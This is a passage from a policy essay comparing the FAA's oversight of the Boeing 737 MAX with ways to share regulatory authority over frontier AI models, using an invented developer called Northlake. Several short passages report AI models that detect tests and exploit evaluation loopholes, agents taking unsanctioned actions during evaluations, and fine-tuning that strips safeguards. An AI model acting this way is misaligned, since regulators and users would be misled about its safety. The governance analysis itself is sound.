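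Democratic staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar view of the FAA in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. Although the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

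### How far other countries relied on the FAA

Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA's work when they validated the MAX, so they too understood MCAS poorly. Brazil's regulator was a partial exception, since it had reportedly listed MCAS among the changes pilots needed to learn about.

This reliance mattered most in the months between the crashes. On 7 November 2018 the FAA told airlines to add instructions for pilots to follow if the stabiliser moved without a command. An internal FAA analysis the following month estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and no major foreign authority grounded the aircraft.

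Witnesses told a Canadian parliamentary inquiry that the country's validation process was rigorous. The House of Commons transport committee's *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents* (2021) nevertheless recommended a full recertification of any critical system that a company connects to a new or modified part. The committee also wanted Canadian officials to be more sceptical of FAA approvals, according to paNOW's *Report says Canada needs to bolster plane certification* (2021). A full recertification would have drawn attention to MCAS only if Boeing had described MCAS accurately.

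### The groundings and the returns

After the second crash, other countries grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so the next day, citing similarities between the two accidents. On 12 March the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft a day later, after evidence from the crash site and satellite data suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. Canada had acted on similar satellite data a few hours earlier, and most of the world's MAX fleet was already on the ground.

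| Authority | Grounding, March 2019 | Approval to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | 2 December 2021 (passenger flights from January 2023) |
| Indonesia | 11 March | Late December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March | 27 January 2021 |
| United Kingdom | 12 March | 27 January 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March | 26 February 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March | 20 January 2021 |
| Brazil | 13 March | 25 November 2020 |
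| United States | 13 March | 18 November 2020 |

AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* lists four conditions that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set for the aircraft's return to service soon after grounding it. Investigators had to understand both accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes, and crews had to be adequately trained. EASA also had to complete its own review of the design, including parts Boeing had not changed.

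European authorities normally adopt the safety directives of the state of design. This time, EASA did not adopt the FAA's directive and set European requirements in *AD 2021-0039* (2021). A separate order, *SD 2021-01* (2021), covered foreign airlines flying into Europe, so EASA could also regulate aircraft that were not on any European register.

The physical changes to the aircraft were the same as those the FAA required, according to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return*. EASA added two operating conditions:

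- Pilots could silence the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, if it went off by mistake. It had shaken continuously during both accident flights and may have distracted the crews.
- Airlines could not use the MAX for a type of high-precision approach in which satellite navigation guides the aircraft along a narrow path.

Boeing also agreed, at EASA's insistence, to improve the aircraft further after it returned to service.

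### What independent reviews added and what they cost

Foreign governments grounded hundreds of 737 MAX aircraft one or two days before the FAA did. No MAX crashed in those two days, so nobody can show that the early groundings saved lives. But the governments had shown that they would act without the United States, the state of design, and this made it harder for the FAA to keep the aircraft flying.

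The later reviews are harder to assess because the authorities worked together before they decided separately. Good Morning America reported that American, Canadian, Brazilian and European officials met in London in September 2020 to review the pilot training. Canada had its own concerns about pilots' workload and the design of the flight controls. The foreign authorities may have influenced the changes the FAA approved first, so the identical hardware doesn't prove their reviews were redundant.

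There was also reason to doubt the FAA's recertification review. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, even though the review was under worldwide scrutiny. Another authority with its own engineers could question such results.

Congress made one European concern an American requirement in December 2022, when it ordered Boeing to give MAX aircraft an additional check on the airflow sensors and a way to silence false stall warnings. The deadlines for new and existing aircraft are counted from the certification of a larger model, the 737-10.

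Around twenty EASA experts worked on the aircraft for about twenty months, according to EASA (2020). Even if they all worked on it full time, that is about 33 person-years, which is modest for an aircraft that carries millions of passengers. EASA's approval came ten weeks after the FAA's, and a 28-day public consultation took up part of that time. Airlines had little use for extra aircraft that winter because of the pandemic, so the delay probably cost them less than in a normal year.

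In January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the whole grounding at more than $18 billion. That sum can't be attributed to foreign regulators' independent decisions, because the FAA was also still grounding the MAX. China's separate decision delayed Boeing much longer than Europe's did. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights more than two years after the American approval, although the pandemic and trade tensions mean that safety concerns can't be assumed to explain the whole delay.

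Smaller authorities found a way to keep their own decision with less work. Britain, which had just left the EU's system, used EASA as its technical agent and reviewed its work, according to Mining Weekly's *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators*. British officials also took part in simulator evaluations. Britain could have refused approval without first repeating twenty months of analysis.

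### The 2020 reforms and staff independence

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Since January 2022, new unit members at makers of large airliners have needed FAA approval before they can make findings. Supervisors who interfere with unit members face civil penalties. The FAA must also review the main assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their systems.

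Boeing moved the management of its unit away from the design engineers and business divisions in 2021. A year later it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members.

The Act also required an outside expert panel to assess the results. The FAA's panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and a review of over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found that Boeing had fewer opportunities to retaliate than before, but could still punish a unit member through her salary or her place on the list for temporary layoffs. Some members said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Others officially had a new supervisor but still reported to the old one.

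Boeing involved the supervisors who controlled engineers' pay and careers in the yearly audit of how those engineers performed their FAA duties. Pressure could also come through the FAA itself. FAA employees described cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the engineer and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either.

The panel's evidence shows that these problems existed but not how common they were. Boeing gave the panel no figures on whether the reforms worked. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Executive pay did little to support the company's promises, since product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the 2022 annual incentive award.

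The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. In September 2025 it proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, partly over an incident after the reforms. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the member had decided the aircraft did not meet the standards. The member's judgement was apparently sound, but the law had not prevented a colleague from pressing for a different decision.

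The FAA can also take back delegated work. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing certificates of airworthiness for individual MAX aircraft. It began returning this task in September 2025, with FAA and Boeing staff issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Taking work back requires enough government staff to do it. In March 2026 the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general said staff shortages made it difficult for the FAA to complete all its required safety inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026).

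### Where the system depends on shared standards

Whether an authority accepts a foreign certificate depends most on common standards. American and European design rules are similar enough that one set of test results can usually support both approvals. Authorities also need to agree on how to apply the rules.

The usual limit for a failure that engineers classify as "hazardous" is a probability of one in ten million per flight hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. With that adjustment, a failure rate of one in ten thousand per flight hour would meet the limit. The team said this was not a standard industry approach. Two authorities could therefore agree on the limit and still disagree about whether MCAS met it.

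Shared guidance can also spread a mistake. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allowed a pilot one second to notice a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so Boeing expected just over one degree of movement before the pilot responded. But the three-second figure dated from the 1960s, and the review team found no studies to support it. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected the problem. A foreign authority that allowed the same four seconds would have accepted Boeing's assumption too.

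Delegation needs written standards so that unit members have something to check a design against. The rules had not anticipated a system like MCAS, which used the stabiliser to change how the controls felt to the pilot. The review team thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood how MCAS used the stabiliser, they would probably have required a separate analysis. That analysis might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

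Two countries need to agree on less technical detail to use Article 83 bis, though both must meet the same international minimum. An emergency grounding requires almost no such agreement. China grounded the 737 MAX because two crashes looked similar, without first having to settle how to calculate the probability of an MCAS failure.

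## Ways to divide authority over frontier AI

Any country can ground an airliner in its own airspace without waiting for the others. If several authorities could each block an AI model in the same way, they would stop more dangerous releases than one authority could, but also more safe ones.

### Three authorities and one release

Suppose three authorities each test a model before release. Each has a 0.2 probability of missing a real danger and a 0.1 probability of wrongly blocking a safe model. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent, so one authority's error doesn't make another's more likely.

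If any one authority may stop the release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. A safe model gets through only when none of them blocks it. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the probability of a wrongful block is 0.271.

If all three must agree to stop a release, a dangerous model gets through unless every authority notices the danger. The probability of a miss rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 0.488. A wrongful block requires all three authorities to make a mistake, which has a probability of 0.001.

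| Rule | Misses a dangerous model | Wrongly blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One authority decides alone | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Any one of three may stop a release | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Two of three must agree to stop it | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| All three must agree to stop it | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| Any of these rules, if all three rely on the same test | 0.200 | 0.100 |

Requiring two of three authorities to agree stops more dangerous models and wrongly blocks fewer safe ones than relying on a single authority. Whether it would be even better to give each authority a veto depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If 50 of every 1,000 releases are dangerous, individual vetoes stop about five more of them than the two-of-three rule does, but wrongly block about 231 more safe models. At that rate, the vetoes are worthwhile only if releasing one dangerous model is at least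 48 times as bad as blocking one safe model. That seems plausible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that gives poor tax advice.

A wrongful block does less harm if it can be lifted quickly, but who may lift a block matters as much as who may impose one. Suppose any of the three authorities may stop a release, and a single reviewer with the same error rates retests the model and may overrule them. The probability of a miss goes back up to 0.206, because the reviewer misses a fifth of the dangerous models that the authorities caught. A better arrangement might let one authority pause a release for a few days but require a second to extend the pause. About 27 percent of safe models would then face a short delay, and fewer than 3 percent a long one.

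The benefit disappears when all three authorities rely on the same test, because they all miss any danger the test misses, whatever the voting rule. If they use a common test for just a tenth of models and test the rest independently, the proportion of dangerous models missed when each authority has a veto rises from 0.8 to 2.7 percent.

Separate tests can also fail for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass tests in London, Brussels and Washington.

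### Research on shared authority

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the view that two agencies doing the same job must be wasteful. His article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* took its main idea from engineering, where each backup part adds to the cost of a machine, but the chance that every part fails at once drops much faster than the cost rises. In the example above, three authorities that each hold a veto miss one twenty-fifth as many dangers as one authority does.

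Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, explained in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) why extra guards may not make a nuclear site safer. A single cause can defeat several safeguards at once. People may also work less carefully because they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes, or take more risks because they feel protected. Shared tests are a more serious worry than careless work, because each authority in the three-authority example would need to miss about 58 percent of dangers before the three together did no better than one careful authority.

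A safeguard can also cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate fitted as a safety device came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Testing AI agents carries a similar risk. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Three authorities running separate tests would create more opportunities for such accidents.

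In *Common Agency* (1986), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied what happens when several parties, called principals, separately reward or penalise the same agent. They found that the principals together pay no more than necessary for what the agent does, but that the agent often does something other than what they would have chosen together. Suppose one regulator fines a developer for late incident reports and another fines it for weak testing. Each can raise its fine to attract more of the safety team's time, and work that neither fine covers, such as looking for unfamiliar dangers, may get less attention. The model fits regulators imperfectly, because statutes usually cap their fines, but the problem would remain even if both regulators were competent and honest.

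In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that a legislature might create overlap on purpose because agencies with a shared task may compete to develop expertise, which also gives the legislature better information. New York's action against Standard Chartered shows both the benefit and the danger of overlap, since a second authority forced a quick result but gave the others little warning. Gersen also described underlap, where no agency clearly has authority. Congress has not yet acted on frontier AI, and the United States currently has both overlap and underlap in this area.

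Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi accepted that much overlap will persist, and in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) they examined ways to manage it, including duties to consult, written agreements, joint rules and coordination by the president. In 2010, for example, the environmental and road-safety agencies issued their rules on car emissions and fuel economy together, so that manufacturers could design one fleet to satisfy both. Merging agencies instead may just move the disagreement inside one department. A duty to consult is much weaker than a duty to obtain consent, which gives the other agency a veto.

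### The case and the six designs

Suppose Northlake, the invented California developer, has sold access to a new model in sixty countries for six weeks. A tester at Japan's AI Safety Institute then finds a simple trick that makes the model write working attacks on hospital computer networks. Northlake thinks the attacks would fail against well-maintained networks and wants to keep selling the model while it builds a filter. The evidence includes a working attack, so sharing it widely would be dangerous.

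Advocates have left parts of most designs open. The table gives the most natural version of each.

| Design | Who may stop the release | Who may order it resumed | Who sees confidential evidence | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National authority over development, local authority over use | The national government; local governments for particular uses in their territory | Each government for its own order | The national government, which decides what to share | National courts |
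| Lead supervisor with a college | The lead supervisor; other members locally in an emergency | The lead supervisor, subject to the college's rules | College members, under confidentiality rules | A board, if a law or treaty makes its decisions binding |
| Deemed compliance | Each authority in its own market | Each authority in its own market | The authority whose approval the others accept | No common body; an authority can stop accepting the approval |
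| Certification of jurisdictions | The developer's home government; importing governments at their borders | The government that stopped it | The home government; certifiers see how it supervises | The certifying organisation, but only about certification |
| Joint testing | Governments under their own laws; the institutes usually cannot | Governments under their own laws | The participating institutes | Nobody; the institutes can publish different conclusions |
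| International body | The body, if a treaty gives it that power | The body | Its inspectors | A governing board or tribunal |

In most of these designs, an authority that lifts its order permits Northlake to resume sales but cannot make it sell a model that the company's safety team now distrusts.

A model whose weights people had already downloaded would be hard to withdraw under any of the six. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models after training and found that further training can remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls on outside platforms may survive. He rated none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Most of the ratings are his own judgement, since a second rater checked only seven. Still, they suggest that a late order to withdraw downloadable weights would mainly slow down casual users.

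### National rules for development, local rules for use

In the United States, this design gives Congress authority over how companies train frontier models and leaves the states to regulate how people use them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced moves toward this design by displacing three kinds of state duty.

The cost of training is important to Frazier's argument in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. He notes that a farmer can build different pig pens for the Californian market, but training a second frontier model would cost about a billion dollars. One state's training rule would therefore change the product nationwide. Frazier would still let states police deception, set terms for their own purchases and require disclosure in particular contexts. He also wants state laws to have expiry dates and independent reviews.

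Frazier's argument is convincing for a rule that dictates training methods. It is much weaker against SB 53 or Illinois's audit, because a developer can publish a framework and hire an auditor without training anything twice. Frazier also argues that states may not fill the gap even when Congress fails to act. Courts have not adopted that rule, and it would leave nobody in charge of frontier safety while Congress debates.

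The boundary is also hard to draw. Northlake's filter would change a finished model, so both levels of government could claim authority over the filter. If it counts as development, Illinois could tell its hospitals to disconnect from the model but could not require the filter, and only the federal government could order a nationwide stop. If the federal government later lifted its order, the hospitals would have to stay disconnected until Illinois agreed. The design also provides no way to coordinate the other fifty-nine countries.

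### A lead supervisor with a college

Under this design, one government would investigate Northlake on behalf of several. The United States would be the likely lead because it is Northlake's home government. Japan would send its evidence to the lead supervisor, which would test the trick against Northlake's internal logs and give every member the same account. Northlake would deal with one set of investigators, and smaller countries would benefit from access they could not get on their own.

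The difficulty comes when the lead agrees with Northlake. Japan would then need a right to suspend the model at home while the others considered the evidence. The lead may also be reluctant to damage a company it regards as a national asset.

Under European privacy law, a binding appeal can correct a lead regulator that is too lenient. The Irish authority, the lead regulator for WhatsApp, proposed a fine of up to €50 million. Other national authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board overruled parts of the draft decision, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. But the case took more than two years from its start in December 2018, and the EU already had common legislation and a common court. A college of regulators from Japan, Britain, the EU and the United States would have neither.

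In the veto model, twenty supervisors miss as many dangers as one if they all rely on the lead supervisor's test.

### Deemed compliance

Governments could instead keep their own authority but accept each other's rules as equivalent. If the EU accepted an American safety audit, Northlake would not have to repeat the audit there. Governments can easily start with one narrow duty, as California has done for incident reports, and none has to take orders from another.

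Acceptance needs regular review because the accepted authority may change its rules or lose staff. The 737 MAX shows the danger of accepting approvals without understanding them. Acceptance can also end for political reasons, as in 2019, when the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges expire during a dispute over a much wider agreement with Switzerland. European courts have also twice struck down arrangements that treated American privacy protection as adequate, and each time companies had to find another legal basis for their data transfers.

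In Northlake's case, the original audit would have missed the trick, and so would every government that relied on it. Each could withdraw its acceptance after the Japanese discovery, but most would have no evidence of their own and would have to ask the American authority, which had missed the weakness, for details. A useful agreement would require immediate notice of new dangers and let each government restrict the model while it checks. It should also specify whether sales may resume automatically once the first authority approves the filter, because Northlake may otherwise need dozens of separate decisions.

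### Certification of whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify governments rather than companies. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country enforces them. Members would refuse imports of products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, and might also refuse to sell that country specialised chips. The proposal does not cover military AI.

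Its advocates hope that governments would join for access to trade. Countries would keep control of their own developers, and the organisation would not need every company's secrets. The FAA already judges foreign regulators in a similar way. It downgraded Mexico's aviation authority in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until September 2023.

In that example, Mexico had good reason to satisfy Washington because it needed the American market. But if an international organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would have to stop buying products built on many of the leading models, and some would probably keep buying them. Inspectors might also find it hard to tell whether a country's regulator was enforcing the rules or only completing the paperwork.

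Certification is too slow to deal with a single dangerous model. Japan would report the model to the American regulator, which would decide whether Northlake must stop. If the regulator refused to act, Japan could complain that the United States no longer met the standards, but that inquiry might take months, and any penalty would affect companies that had done nothing wrong. Certification could improve supervision before a release, but an emergency would still require another procedure.

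### Joint testing by national institutes

National institutes have already tested models together. The American and British institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and later did the same for OpenAI's o1. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of such institutes. An early exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 showed that small differences in how teams ran a test could change a model's score, so part of the network's value is in agreeing on methods.

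Joint testing makes good use of scarce experts and does not require a treaty. In Northlake's case, it would probably give the quickest reliable answer. British and American testers could try the Japanese trick within days, using a secure copy of the evidence, and tell their governments whether it worked. If all three results matched, they would be hard to dismiss, and Northlake might withdraw the model voluntarily. If it refused, the institutes could do little more than publish their conclusions, and they might have to leave out the most persuasive evidence.

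When institutes agree on testing methods, they also come to share the same weaknesses, which removes the benefit of having several authorities. They could reduce this problem by using the same definitions and report format but keeping some test questions private and letting separate teams choose how to attack the model. This would cost more than a single shared exercise and leave some disagreements between institutes unexplained, which developers would dislike.

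### An international body

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need something like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities. Inspectors from a neutral body could check a developer without leaving the decision to its home government. Countries without a frontier developer would have a say, and a single order could cover all sixty markets.

The IAEA cannot shut down a plant, but it can report a country to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, has a veto. If all five had to agree before the Council could stop Northlake's model, and each independently missed danger with the same 0.2 probability as before, they would fail to stop a dangerous model 67 percent of the time, even if none of them considered which country the developer came from. A body that could order a pause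 by majority vote would act more often, but the countries with the most advanced developers have the least reason to accept it.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions. If that prediction is right, negotiations would start too late to help Northlake's customers.

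One organisation holding details of every known weakness would also be a valuable target for spies. If a single body makes the final decision, nobody else can correct its mistakes. A treaty could limit that problem by letting each country keep a model out of its own market even after the body allows sales to resume.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, have agreed to something much more modest. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents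 and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two governments would share. On 3 October, the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described a notification system as a future US proposal.

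Progress since then has been hard to confirm. On 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks but does not mention the channel.

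Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. None of these accounts describes a working channel or either government using one.

For the channel to work, each government must learn about incidents from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both would need domestic rules requiring major developers to report incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably dedicated technical staff. Without a federal reporting statute, the US government would depend on voluntary reports and whatever California or New York passed on. Schwab and colleagues note that neither California's law nor the EU AI Act requires reports of near misses, or counts related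 incidents together when each is too small to report alone. Governments relying on similar rules could miss early signs of a larger problem.

The experts VOA interviewed had different incidents in mind. Triolo suggested a warning whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but generate many more messages. It would have covered the Hugging Face break-in if the platform's systems had been in China, while Chan's might not have.

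If Northlake's model attacked a hospital in Shanghai by accident, the channel could help Chinese officials understand that the United States had not ordered the attack. That may be its most valuable use, because a government that suspects a deliberate attack might retaliate before it learns the truth. American officials could also send technical indicators that help hospitals recognise the attack, without revealing the method behind it. But Chinese officials could not use the channel to make Northlake stop, to see the company's evidence or to challenge an American decision to let sales resume.

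Sceptics doubt that either government would disclose a serious weakness to its main rival. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers days before the Shenzhen summit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. A false or incomplete warning could also increase suspicion. These objections are strong against sharing test results but weaker against a short message that an attack was accidental, because both governments benefit if the recipient believes it. The two governments could rehearse such a message with an invented incident before a real one gives either a reason to withhold information.
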